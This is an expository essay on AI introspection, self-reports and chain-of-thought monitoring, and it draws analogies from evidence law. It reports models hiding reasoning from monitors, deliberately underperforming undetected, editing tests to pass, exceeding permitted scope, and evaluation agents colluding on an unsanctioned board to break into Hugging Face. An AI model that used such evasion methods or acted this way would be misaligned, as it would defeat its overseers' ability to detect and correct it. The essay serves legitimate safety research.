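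On one view, strong introspection requires an internal representation that is *about* another internal state. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever its activity exceeds some threshold could be accurate without one. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, think this requirement is too strict. They count detecting an internal change as introspection if the report depends on the change through an internal route and doesn't merely translate it into words.

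A reviewer can leave that dispute open, since people rely on smoke alarms that represent nothing about themselves. The trials with misleading prompts matter more to her because they produce false alarms that Lindsey's control trials could not have revealed. A false alarm rate of zero without such prompts doesn't show that the rate will stay at zero when a conversation pushes the model in some direction.

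### Altered activity and unchanged answers

In August 2026 a study with stricter controls found no ability at all. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, gave eight open models ordinary benchmark questions, altered part of their internal activity, and asked whether their computation had changed. Ferrara compared the answers with those from three kinds of control:

- sham runs, in which nothing had changed
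- runs with a random disturbance, which for one model matched the real alteration in its effect on the output
- an unaltered copy of the model that saw only the visible text

None of the eight models did better than guessing. The result is most precise for Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, whose reports had an AUROC of 0.5007 over 11,216 pairs of altered and sham runs, where 0.5 is guessing. The comparison across all eight models has only 508 usable pairs, so it could easily miss a modest ability in one of the others.

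The alterations did leave a trace. A probe trained on the same activity distinguished altered runs from sham runs with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen and 75.0% in Mistral, compared with 50% for guessing. Ferrara also gave a copy of Qwen a little extra training (fine-tuning) on 800 labelled examples. The copy then answered correctly on all 200 new trials, half of which contained an alteration.

Even without this training, Qwen's stated confidence weakly indicated whether a real alteration had occurred, with an AUROC of 0.647. Qwen almost always answered that nothing had changed, but it stated lower confidence when something had.

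Several differences could explain why Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes passed Lindsey's test while these models failed Ferrara's. Size is one candidate, since Ferrara's models had at most 15 billion parameters. But when Zou and colleagues tested one of those models, Llama-3.1-8B, it correctly identified which of ten positions held an injected concept in 44% of injection trials. They had chosen the concepts, layer and injection strength that worked best, and the model also named a position in 37% of trials without an injection.

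The kind of alteration probably matters too. Lindsey injected patterns that represented concepts. When he injected random patterns instead, Opus 4.1 detected only 9 in 100, even at a greater strength. The format of the answer may matter as well. Ferrara required answers in a fixed data format, and Macar and colleagues found that a rigid format suppressed detection in Gemma3-27B, though not in a much larger Qwen model.

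Results also depend on where in the network the change happens. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) asked a 32-billion-parameter model which of nine sentences they had altered internally. It was right 89.6% of the time when they made the change at the first layer, but only 37.7% of the time six layers later.

The simplest account that fits all this is that alterations usually leave a trace, but the trace affects what the model says only under some conditions. Post-training makes "no" the default answer, and a different prompt or further training can let the trace change that answer. For Ferrara's models this is a guess, because nobody has shown that a learned "no" is why they didn't report alterations. A probe's success also doesn't prove that the model itself can use the trace. Rubin and colleagues' probe found the altered sentence 37.2%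 of the time, compared with 11% by chance, in a network with random weights that had learned nothing.

### A state that changes behaviour

A model's failure to report a state matters more if that state has effects. Ferrara (2026) tested one such state in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*. It was a "pain direction" that other researchers had found in open models, a pattern that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and similar states. Ferrara added it to Qwen2.5-32B during neutral tasks, then asked the model whether anything had changed. The model named pain in none of 2,880 trials, although a probe could tell the pain pattern from the sadness pattern almost perfectly.

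In a separate test, Ferrara offered the model a choice between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp. The model deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials under the pain pattern and in 16% to 29% under the sadness pattern. An overseer who relied on the model's answers would have missed the state that made it delete the photographs.

"Pain" may be the wrong name for the state. When Ferrara had a model complete sentences that ended in "I feel:", the pattern produced words such as "guilty" and "ashamed", and none of the 160 completions mentioned physical pain. So a model reporting accurately might have had reason not to choose "pain" from a list. But Qwen2.5-32B in its ordinary form also answered that nothing had changed in all 17,640 reports, thousands of which followed a real injection, and neither result shows that the model felt anything.

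### Reports of preferences

Safety cases often depend on a model's preferences, which researchers can also plant. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model to choose on behalf of 100 fictional characters. One, Gregor Samsa, was buying a washing machine and gave fixed weights to noise, price and other features. The researchers set these weights at random and never stated them, so the model could learn them only from example choices. In separate conversations, they asked the model how much each feature mattered.

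The model learned to act on its planted preferences before it could describe how it chose. Early in training, its choices correlated at 0.82 with the planted preferences, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. Later the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained it to report. Before its reports improved, a reviewer who asked the model about its preferences would have got fluent but mostly wrong answers.

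Atkinson and colleagues also found a way to check a report without trusting its content. They measured how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting. The two patterns of contribution were more similar in accurate reporters (0.34 on average) than in inaccurate ones (0.08). This suggests that an accurate report draws on the same internal cause as the choice. The preferences belonged to invented characters, so the method still needs testing on goals that a model pursues as its own.

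A model's report of an inner state can be accurate even if that state didn't cause the report. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calls this causal bypass. Suppose some internal signal usually rises when a text is about food. A model trained to report the signal may instead learn to check whether the text is about food, and its reports will be wrong whenever the signal doesn't match the topic. Tang and colleagues found that ordinary training on correct reports leads to causal bypass. Training on cases in which researchers had altered the signal reduced the bypass and made reports more accurate, especially on unfamiliar data.

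### Where a denial of consciousness comes from

Nobody knows how to plant an experience, or how to identify one in a model independently of what the model says. Research on reports of consciousness has therefore turned to where the words come from. Šekrst traced them in two families of small open models, Pythia and OLMo 2, whose developers published the training text and saved copies of the models at many stages. She counted how often the phrase "as an AI language model" occurs in each body of text, per billion tokens (word-sized pieces of text):

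| Training text | Stage | Occurrences per billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile | Pretraining, Pythia | 0 |
| Dolma | Pretraining, OLMo 2 (approximate match) | 0.28 |
| Example dialogues | Post-training, OLMo 2 | 2,664 |
| Pairs of preferred and rejected answers | Post-training, OLMo 2 | 4,907 |

The models' behaviour followed the same course. Šekrst gave OLMo the opening "As an AI language model, I don't have" and measured the probability that the next word would be "feelings". The probability stayed flat over four trillion tokens of pretraining, ending at 0.0013, then rose to 0.2461 after training on about 0.65 billion tokens of chosen example dialogues. She had expected the model to pick up the denial from the web during pretraining, since Dolma contains chatbot transcripts.

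Training on preferred answers, by contrast, left that probability almost unchanged but cut the rate at which the model said yes to direct questions, most of them about its inner life, from 25.2% to 12.4%. The people who compare answers at this stage can't see any internal state, so nothing in the process would correct a false denial.

The finished model's account of itself changed with the wording of the prompt. Asked "Are you conscious?", it said no in 23 of 25 samples. When Šekrst told it to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it said yes in 19 of 25. When she asked it to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human's day in 24 of 25, with river walks and birdsong.

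### Three conditions for admitting a self-report

Šekrst uses the courtroom term "admissibility" for the standard she proposes. A self-report is admissible as evidence of a system's inner states only if it meets three conditions:

1. Its content stays the same when someone reframes the question, even if the new wording presupposes the opposite answer.
2. The "I" in the report refers to the system that produced it, under all of those wordings.
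3. Either no stage of training deliberately installed that form of words as the system's default, or the report demonstrably depends on an internal state that researchers have identified without relying on such reports. To demonstrate this, they would alter the state, leave the prompt alone and see whether the report changes.

OLMo's denials of an inner life change with the prompt. The model denied having one in 58.8% of answers to plain questions, and in 92% when the prompt had just told it that it had none. The denials also come from post-training, and nobody has shown that they depend on any state they describe. The "yes" that OLMo gives when told to ignore its guidelines fails as evidence for the same reasons. A developer who quotes a trained denial as reassurance therefore has no better evidence than a campaigner who quotes a chatbot's plea not to be switched off. Šekrst accepts that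 this doesn't weaken doubts about machine consciousness that rest on other grounds.

Reports from models that have only been pretrained fail as evidence for a different reason. Nobody selected the models' words, so the reports meet the condition on provenance, but the "I" in them seldom refers to the model. After pretraining, 74% of the statements in which OLMo spoke as an AI were responses to prompts that asked it to continue a story about a chatbot.

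Šekrst wants to exclude trained denials instead of giving them less weight, because they look like first-person reports and so mislead readers. That is a strong reason for keeping them out of a press statement, but a reviewer who knows they came from training could give them no weight.

Concept injection shows that a model could satisfy the dependence condition. Šekrst cites Lindsey's result as a real but unreliable example involving states, such as "bread", that nobody takes for feelings. Meeting the condition doesn't make reports accurate, since a report that responds to a state one time in five meets it while missing most cases. Reports can also be unstable. Giving Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' model a single explanatory document raised the rate at which it reported an injection from almost zero to 39.9%.

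Ferrara's pain study comes close to the test Šekrst describes. Ferrara altered a state that other researchers had identified from descriptions of pain, and the reports barely changed. If they had changed, that would have shown that the reports depended on the state but left open whether the state was felt.

### Would people pass?

People learn to talk about feelings from other people, so their reports count as evidence only if they depend on the states they describe. Šekrst argues that they do, since reports of sensation vary with the strength of the stimulus, and after some kinds of brain damage, people can respond to objects they say they cannot see. But the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson found in 1977 that people also confidently explain their own behaviour when they can't be tracking its real cause. Šekrst's standard rejects those explanations, which she counts in its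 favour because psychologists already distrust them.

Šekrst's case is weaker on the question she put to the models. A person asked "Are you conscious?" always says yes, so the answer doesn't vary with anything. She replies that the ability behind the answers has to depend on inner states, but each answer doesn't, and that the answers stop under anaesthesia. She also expects that people just told they have no inner life would reject the idea, but she hasn't tested this.

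The evidence so far is against models having a single general ability to introspect, so a developer can't easily borrow that reply to argue that a model which can report injected concepts should also be believed about its feelings. Lindsey found that one introspective task depended on a different layer from two others, and models that Ferrara trained to report some emotional states mostly failed to report states they hadn't been trained on.

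Šekrst's models had between 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters, far fewer than the assistants people use, and she did not run the intervention her third condition requires. She notes that a failure at that size would be ambiguous, because the model might be too small to report on itself. Larger models may also have learned different habits. In its published constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to express uncertainty about its consciousness, and nobody has tested that uncertainty with Šekrst's set of rewordings. Outsiders can't trace the source of that uncertainty without the post-training data. A developer has that data for its own model, and could count the phrases and run the intervention before citing any of the model's reports about its inner life.

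## Is a chain of thought a record of reasoning or an account of it?

A model gives a self-report when someone questions it, often after the work is over, but it writes its chain of thought during the work. Later steps can depend on what it has already written, so the text can be part of the reasoning, like figures on scratch paper. The text can also be an account produced alongside an answer that the model reached in some other way. Which one it is depends largely on how hard the task is for that model.

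### Scratch paper and storytelling

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) explains why hard tasks force a model to write. In nearly all leading models, information moves in one direction through a fixed number of layers, and a model can bring a result from the last layer back to the first only by writing it down and reading it again. A long enough series of steps that each depend on the one before therefore has to pass through the text.

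Suppose a small model has to start with 7, double it, subtract 5, triple the result and add 4. It writes 14, 9, 27 and 31. A researcher then stops it after the second step, changes the 9 to an 8 and lets it continue. If the model is relying on its written steps, it will write 24 and then 28. If it answers 31, it either had the answer already or noticed the error and went back to the question.

*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) reports on edits of this kind. Models with up to 14 billion parameters could not solve problems of four or more steps internally. On those problems they almost never repaired an edit silently, and the larger models followed the altered text more consistently than the smaller ones.

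An easy question gives a different result. A model might correctly pick Rome when asked which of Rome, New York, Madrid and Naples lies farthest north. Given the same question with a note that the answer key says New York, it might pick New York and write that New York has much colder winters than the southern European cities, so it must lie farther north. If the same switch happens over many repeats, the note caused it, because nothing else changed. The argument about winters is plausible but had little to do with the answer.

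Researchers ran many tests of this design in 2025. In the best known, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic planted six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. When models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are long out of date, and a model can take a hint without writing out its reasoning, so these figures are poor evidence about tasks that require written reasoning.

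OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a more extreme example. Researchers asked the model which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse", and told it to think about anything else. Astra wrote about sunlight crossing a wooden desk and a ceramic mug near the window, then gave the correct answer.

Models often write down their reasoning even when they don't have to, and a monitor can catch a good deal of misconduct by reading it. In Ozer and Nti's impossible coding tasks, the models that cheated nearly always recognised the contradictory test in their reasoning, though their reports often didn't explain it. But Korbak and colleagues warn that a clean chain of thought is not strong evidence of safety if the model could have done the incriminating reasoning without writing it down.

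### Faithfulness and monitorability

Faithfulness is how closely a chain of thought matches the computation that produced the answer. Monitorability is how well a monitor, usually another model, can detect a given behaviour by reading the chain of thought.

A chain of thought can give a model's real reasons and still be of little use to a monitor. For example, a model might explain why it thinks a program is secure in such technical detail that the monitor can't tell whether its reasons are right. A chain of thought can also be useful when the reasons it gives are false. If a model writes that it will edit a test and gives a false reason for doing so, the monitor would still catch the edit.

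*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) looked for both situations in open models. In the first study, DeepSeek-14B examined code for security flaws, and the researchers found a pattern in its internal activity that accompanied the written step of identifying a flaw. Removing that pattern changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while removing random patterns changed between 5 and 11. The researchers also gave a jury of three OpenAI models the code, the reasoning, the model's answer and the correct answer, and asked whether the analysis was correct, partly correct or incorrect. The jury matched the human label 42% of the time. Always answering "correct" would have matched it 53% of the time.

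One of the analyses claimed that null characters in a string would make a program set aside too little memory for two copies of it. The jury accepted this, but the function that measures the string and the functions that copy it all stop at the same null character, so the copies would fit. Across three models, the jury identified only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. Two people who saw the same material agreed moderately well, so the task was not impossible.

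In the second study, a monitor correctly identified whether a hint from an authority had changed a model's answer. Seven kinds of internal analysis failed to isolate a compact mechanism for the change, so nobody could confirm that the model's text reflected what had happened inside it.

Neither study separates the two properties cleanly. Removing the pattern had only a borderline statistically significant effect on the verdicts, and Li and colleagues accept that this result does not validate the reasoning text as a whole. In the hint study, a rule that looked only at the final answer did as well as the monitor, so the reasoning text may have added nothing to the monitor's performance. Li and colleagues' practical conclusion doesn't depend on a clean separation, though. They want anyone who makes a claim about oversight to name the property it concerns, state what material the monitor saw,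 and mark each link in the argument as supported, unsupported or assumed. A developer that has tested only a monitor would then have to list faithfulness as an assumption or leave it out.

### Can a model hide reasoning it has to write?

In 2025 Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed that monitoring a model's chain of thought works when the model can't do the task without it. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) describes their test of this. They gave models tasks that required written reasoning, and increasing help in hiding that reasoning from a monitor. Specific plans for hiding it had intermediate success, and plans found by automated search worked better. With enough training against the monitor, models evaded it completely.

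OpenAI ran a harder version on GPT-6 Astra. The model had to do a software task and secretly solve an unrelated maths problem, chosen to require 1,000 to 32,000 tokens of output. Astra solved the problems, but a monitor that could see Astra's text and actions and was looking for irrelevant maths detected the hidden work every time. OpenAI infers that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to misconduct that needs no written reasoning.

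The commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* disputes that inference. A model could need to write in order to finish a task without needing to write the part that would give it away. Similarly, a revolutionary who knows the secret police will read his notebook can still use it for train timetables if he leaves out the plot. The maths test does not cover this possibility, because in that test the hidden work was also the work that needed writing down.

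Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, produced failures of this kind in four open models, on harmless tasks. In one task, a model diagnosed thyroid disease from a patient's age, sex and laboratory values. They measured how often the text left out a factor that had influenced the diagnosis:

1. Sample many answers with the factor in the prompt and many without it. Suppose the model gives the correct diagnosis 60% of the time with the factor and 45% without it.
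2. Calculate the smallest share of correct answers that the factor must have influenced. Here it is (60 − 45) / 60, or 25%.
3. Count how often the text of those correct answers mentions the factor's influence. Suppose it does so in 2% of them.
4. Divide the rate of mention by the minimum rate of influence. The score is 2/25, or 0.08. A score of 1 is the maximum, and anything lower means the text omits the influence at least some of the time.
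5. To restrict the test to necessary reasoning, keep only the cases where the model gives that diagnosis less than 1% of the time when it has to answer without writing.

In the real experiment, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers that required written reasoning, and a clinical attribute influenced at least 24%. The written reasoning almost never mentioned either. The method gives only a minimum share for the whole set of answers and can't show which answers either factor influenced.

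Bürger and colleagues therefore divide necessity into levels, according to what the model needs the writing for:

| Level | What the model needs the text for | Example with the patient's age | Monitoring results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Possibly nothing | The case is so easy that the model could diagnose it without writing | Failures, as in the hint tests |
| 1 | Reaching the answer | The model has to write to convert the laboratory values, but can take age into account in one unwritten step | Failures |
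| 2 | Handling the factor in question | Age subtly biases the written steps and can't act apart from them | Failures |
| 3 | Sustained work on that factor | The model has to devote many steps in a row mainly to age | Probably where Emmons's tests belong; near-perfect detection |

One prediction is that monitoring becomes reliable at level 3 if the work is long enough, unless the model has trained against the monitor, can control its text well or writes illegibly. A developer who shows only that a task requires written reasoning has reached level 1. A chain of thought that leaves out a patient's sex is harmless when sex is a proper medical consideration, but the same omission would hide an improper consideration.

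### Measurements from 2026

As recently as March 2026, OpenAI could treat models' lack of control over their reasoning text as good news, and published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, has much more control. To measure it, OpenAI gives a model a problem and an instruction about the form of its reasoning, such as to write only in lowercase. The UK AI Security Institute ran its own tests on the same model:

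| Measurement | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Followed an instruction about its reasoning text, in texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Followed such an instruction (AI Security Institute) | 48% | 93% |
| Length of maths problem it solves half the time without writing (AI Security Institute) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Deliberately wrong answers that a monitor caught from the text, when researchers told the model to hide them (OpenAI) | nearly 100% | below 11% |

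The institute cautions that the figure of 30.9 minutes may be too high, because Astra may have met some of the problems in training.

OpenAI also measures monitorability directly, with a suite of tests from *Monitoring Monitorability*. In some tests, the monitor has to detect whether a planted hint influenced the model's answer. In others, it has to identify which steps the model took, or whether the model's work has some property, such as cheating on a coding task. The score is the share of positive cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero because it clears no negative cases.

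Astra scored lower than Sol at most lengths of reasoning text. Most of the gap came from Astra writing less, and sometimes nothing. The gap narrowed when the researchers compared longer texts, but it remained in a test involving a patient's opinion on a health question. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, while its reasoning text gave seemingly independent grounds for them, as in the example of New York's winters.

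Monitors that could see Astra's actions did much better. In one test, researchers told Astra to attack a decoy system. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught every successful attack until Astra was told about the monitor. Astra then wrote much less reasoning, and none at all in some successful attacks. A monitor that could see everything still caught every successful attack. Seeing actions helps less with detecting deliberate underperformance, because a wrong answer given on purpose looks like any other wrong answer.

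Many of the most worrying results come from runs in which researchers asked the model to misbehave or hide something. OpenAI found that Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often than Sol, and cited this as its reason for releasing Astra. But *Astra is hard to monitor* points out that some of OpenAI's evidence for Astra's good behaviour comes from reading its chain of thought. That evidence is weaker if the chain of thought has become less informative.

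The decline probably extends beyond one model. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening in the institute's pre-deployment tests. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their text as they scale. It studied what a model can do without writing out its reasoning and how well it controls what it writes, as proxies for monitorability. Models can do more without written reasoning if they predict text better before post-training or have certain changes in architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase models' control over what they write. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*,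 wants every leading developer to publish how its models' skill at predicting text relates to what they can do without written reasoning.

This is compatible with the finding that larger models follow their written steps more closely. A more capable model can do more tasks internally, but it may rely more on the text when a task is too long for that. So a developer who finds that one model needs to write out its steps for a task can't assume that its successor will too.

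### Palmer v. Hoffman and the pressures of training

Reasoning text that a model needs to reach its answer has something in common with the ledgers and other business records that courts admit. The model writes it routinely and acts on it, and a false figure in it would tend to make the answer wrong.

In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the US Supreme Court held that a company's routine of making a record is not enough to make it admissible as a business record. A train had hit a car at a crossing, injuring Hoffman and killing his wife. Two days later, the train's engineer gave a signed statement to a railroad official and a state representative. He died before the trial, and the railroad offered the statement as a record made in the regular course of business, arguing that it always took such statements after accidents. The Court refused to admit it. Railroads need payrolls and bills of lading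 to run trains, but the Court wrote that the "primary utility" of accident reports "is in litigating, not in railroading".

For a chain of thought, the equivalent question is whether the model wrote the text to get the work done or to satisfy a reader. The model's training history helps answer this, because training can give the text a second purpose. Developers can easily save every chain of thought automatically, but doing so doesn't answer the question.

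When training rewards only the final answer, the text faces no direct pressure except to help produce that answer. Korbak and colleagues note that it may then contain things the answer would lose reward for showing, such as an intention to cheat. Several practices can change this:

- **Grading the text itself.** A developer may reward reasoning that is short, tidy or inoffensive. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, warn that penalising particular content pushes a model to hide bad intentions instead of changing its behaviour.
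- **Grading the answer for appearance.** The same weights produce the text and the answer, so training a model to give agreeable answers may also make its reasoning more agreeable.
- **Accidental grading.** The reasoning can leak into what the grader sees. This happened in the training of several OpenAI models, and the company's analyses found no clear drop in monitorability.
- **Rewarding the wrong thing.** *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) adds rewards that fail to capture what the developer wanted.

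A developer's assurance that it never graded the reasoning text is relevant but not conclusive. OpenAI is fairly confident that direct grading put no significant pressure on Astra's reasoning, yet the model's control over its reasoning text increased during reinforcement learning. Training on reasoning text also doesn't always make it harder to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that training specifically for monitorability improved it, including in models where it had already declined. Nobody yet knows how well the improvement survives further training or deliberate evasion. A reviewer therefore needs to know what the training rewarded, as well as whether it graded the text directly.

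A similar problem arises when a model knows that somebody reads its text. Courts admit ledgers even though bookkeepers know that auditors may read them. The knowledge matters if it changes what the writer puts down, and for Astra this depended on the task. Astra wrote less while attacking the decoy when it was told about the monitor. In a test of deliberate underperformance, the same kind of message made no clear difference until researchers also told Astra to evade detection. A developer would have to measure the effect on the behaviour its claim is about.

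The later history of *Palmer* suggests treating damaging text differently from reassuring text. The drafters of the federal rules cited cases about doctors' reports on personal-injury plaintiffs, in which one court excluded a report offered by the side that had commissioned it and another admitted a report offered by the opposing side. By analogy, if training has rewarded innocent-looking reasoning, a developer shouldn't be able to rely on such reasoning as proof of good conduct. A reviewer could still use an incriminating passage against the developer's claim, since the model wrote it despite that training.

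### Proof of a fact and proof of a plan

Suppose a coding model writes, "The login test is outdated, so I'll change the expected value to make it pass." A reviewer could use the first half as evidence that the test was outdated, or the second half as evidence of what the model intended.

Hearsay law treats these uses differently. Rule 803(3) of the Federal Rules of Evidence admits a person's statement of their current motive, intent or plan, but generally not a statement of memory or belief offered to prove the fact remembered or believed. Under this rule, a man's letter saying that he will travel to Kansas next week can be used to prove that he planned to go, but his letter saying that his brother went there last week can't be used to prove that the brother went.

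The distinction suits a chain of thought well. To find out whether the test was outdated, the reviewer should check the specification. No file outside the model records its plan, but the chain of thought has an advantage over a later self-report because the model wrote it before acting. If the model also reads the sentence stating its plan and acts on it, that sentence helps carry out the plan, like an item on a shopping list, even if the belief behind the plan is false.

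Investigators used reasoning text in this way after OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. The independent evaluator METR examined the agents' actions and reasoning in its August report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answer keys.

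An agent looking for the scoring rules and an agent looking for answers might take many of the same steps, so a list of those steps might not reveal the motive. The motive matters for the remedy, because locking up the answer keys would do little to stop agents looking for the scoring rules. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI has said that its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught the activity if it had been running.

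Agents that have been exchanging messages may pick up their reasons from one another, so several hundred agents giving the same reason are not several hundred independent witnesses. A reviewer could look for agents that wrote about their aims before they read the board, and check whether each agent's actions fit the motive it wrote down. An agent's choice to pass over available answers and read the scoring rules supports METR's conclusion better than anything it writes about its aims.

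A motive written in a chain of thought can also be an excuse. The AI Security Institute tested Astra on simulated cybersecurity challenges in which it could attack targets outside the permitted scope. In a subset of runs especially likely to tempt it, Astra considered the scope in its reasoning every time but still often went beyond it. This is good evidence that Astra was aware of the limits, and it makes an innocent oversight less likely. Astra also frequently wrote that the environment might be simulated, which it was. But the institute notes that in earlier incidents, other developers' models wrongly stated that parts of a real environment were simulated before they went out of scope. The written reasoning alone doesn't show whether such a belief caused the action or merely accompanied it.

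Text that bears on motive helps assign responsibility as well as prevent harm. Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability. If Astra's successors write less, investigators of the next incident may have only a list of actions.

### Schulz's two-part safety case

An incriminating passage is useful evidence whether or not the model had to write it. Safety cases mostly depend on the absence of such passages, which is much harder to interpret. Schulz proposes an argument with two parts to deal with this:

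1. Without its chain of thought, the model can't carry out the dangerous task.
2. If the model uses its chain of thought to carry out the task, the monitor will detect it.

A developer might worry that a model will copy its own weights to an outside server. The developer first shows that the model fails the relevant tasks when it is prevented from reasoning in writing, and then shows that the monitor catches the written reasoning that would let it succeed. If both claims hold, the model can't copy its weights without writing out reasoning that the monitor would catch.

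For this argument, the chain of thought only has to be faithful enough that the model cannot do the dangerous reasoning without the monitor noticing. It may still contain irrelevant reasoning or a mistaken account of how the model chose a restaurant. Schulz would also need a separate argument for every route to catastrophe that requires no monitorable reasoning.

The test behind the claim of inability can overstate or understate what the model can do unaided. If the developer blocks the space set aside for reasoning but allows a long answer, the model may reason in the answer and score too high. It will score too low if it gains from producing meaningless filler, which gives it more room to compute, or if it fails on purpose. Astra's ability to underperform without detection is therefore a problem for both parts of the argument, because it could make a capable model look incapable, or make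 a model that can hide its reasoning look as though it can't.

How hard the developer must try to defeat the monitor depends on what the case is for. If the monitor has to stop misconduct after release, Schulz would let testers use any prompt that might help the model evade it, since a widely used model will encounter descriptions of such methods anyway. If the monitor only has to reveal bad tendencies during testing, the developer can control what the model reads, so the standard can be lower. Comparing the pressure from deliberate training against a monitor with the pressure from a model's ordinary training is an open problem.

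When Schulz published the roadmap in October 2025, it seemed unlikely that a model could do anything catastrophic without writing out its reasoning. Astra's result on maths problems doesn't show that a model can, but each new model now needs fresh tests to support the claim that it can't.

### A foundation for reasoning text

Schulz's argument, the experiments and the analogy with *Palmer* suggest four things a developer should show before relying on a clean chain of thought. No law or safety standard prescribes this list.

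- **The model needed the reasoning.** The developer should show that this model can't do the task without writing, and that the incriminating part of the work also has to appear in the text.
- **The developer has disclosed the training history.** This includes any reward or penalty on the text, any accidental grading, and what the model had learned or been told about monitoring.
- **The text is complete and legible.** A summary may omit doubts and changes of mind that a monitor needs. In the AI Security Institute's tests of Astra, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing on long simulated cybersecurity runs. The institute could generally follow the raw text but found more phrases with unclear meaning than before.
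- **The monitor's miss rate is known.** The developer should measure it on the behaviour in question, with the same information the monitor has in use, and report the false alarm rate too.

Davies and Bearman draw a similar list from the literature on monitoring failures. They ask developers to disclose outside access to the raw text and the model's basic architecture, how readable the text is, how faithful it is, how much harmful behaviour escapes the monitor, and how much the text adds to monitoring actions alone. As of mid-October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each disclosed some of these. Each item had been disclosed by at least one company, but no company had disclosed all five. The list has no separate item for training history. It does include faithfulness, though a case built on Schulz's argument can do without most of it.

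The developer in the tampering case cites a chain of thought with no plan to edit the test. Changing one expected value in a file takes very little reasoning, so a capable model could probably do it without writing anything incriminating, and the evidence would not meet the first requirement. The monitor might also miss a plan that the model did write down. In OpenAI's impossible coding tasks, Astra often described a workaround as ordinary code modularisation, while Sol more openly described bypassing the constraint. The developer would do better to compare the test file before and after the run and, if the model changed it, use the chain of thought to find out why.

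## What must be shown before an interpretability readout counts?

A model that controls its reasoning text well can leave a plan out of it, but it does not write its internal activity for anyone to read. Software copies that activity while the model runs, and a tool converts it into a score, a diagram or a sentence. In that respect a readout resembles the registry entry for Susan Hall's USB stick, but the conversion is much less certain. An interpretability tool infers something nobody has observed, such as an intention to cheat, from numbers nobody fully understands, whereas Windows records an event that its programmers designed it to record.

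### How a probe gets its score

At each layer, a model's activity is a list of several thousand numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. Suppose the list had only two numbers, 2 and −1, with weights of 1.5 and 0.5 and a constant of −6. The total would be 3 − 0.5 − 6 = −3.5, which the commonly used logistic function converts to about 0.03, the score in the tampering case.

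To set the weights, the developer collects runs in which it knows whether the model tampered and records the activity at the same point in each. An algorithm then adjusts the weights until the tampered runs score near 1 and the clean ones near 0. With thousands of weights and a few hundred examples, the algorithm can often separate the two groups by chance, so the developer has to test the probe on runs that were not used in training. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, trained a probe to detect answers that gave in to a user's preference. They measured an AUROC of 0.77 on the training examples and warn that this figure is probably too high.

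Held-out runs can also be too similar to the training runs. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained copies of a small Qwen model to keep different secret words, and their probes identified the words almost perfectly. But activity from the same copy appeared in both the training and test data, so a probe could have succeeded by recognising the copy. A tampering probe might likewise learn to recognise a particular coding task. To rule this out, the developer should hold back whole tasks and whole methods of tampering for the test.

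### Rounding and different text

The same probe can produce different results on the same prompt if the developer changes how the model runs. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the last digits. Graphics processors change that order depending on the batch size, the number of requests they handle at once.

Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured how batch size and number format affected 768 probes that classified film reviews or spam messages from the activity of three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Khatri trained each probe under one combination of these settings, applied it under others, and compared the classifications case by case.

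| What differed between the two runs | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Batch size only, with 32-bit numbers | 0 of 201,960 |
| Batch size or number format, at the end of the prompt | 0.076% |
| The same, on generated text that matched | 0.12–0.15% |
| The same, on generated text that had diverged | 12.9% |

Rounding had little effect on the probes, but it sometimes changed the text the models wrote. In a common 16-bit format, changing only the batch size produced a different first word or word-piece in 2.1% of cases and a different twentieth one in 25%. Most of the changed verdicts did not show up in overall accuracy, because errors in one direction cancelled errors in the other.

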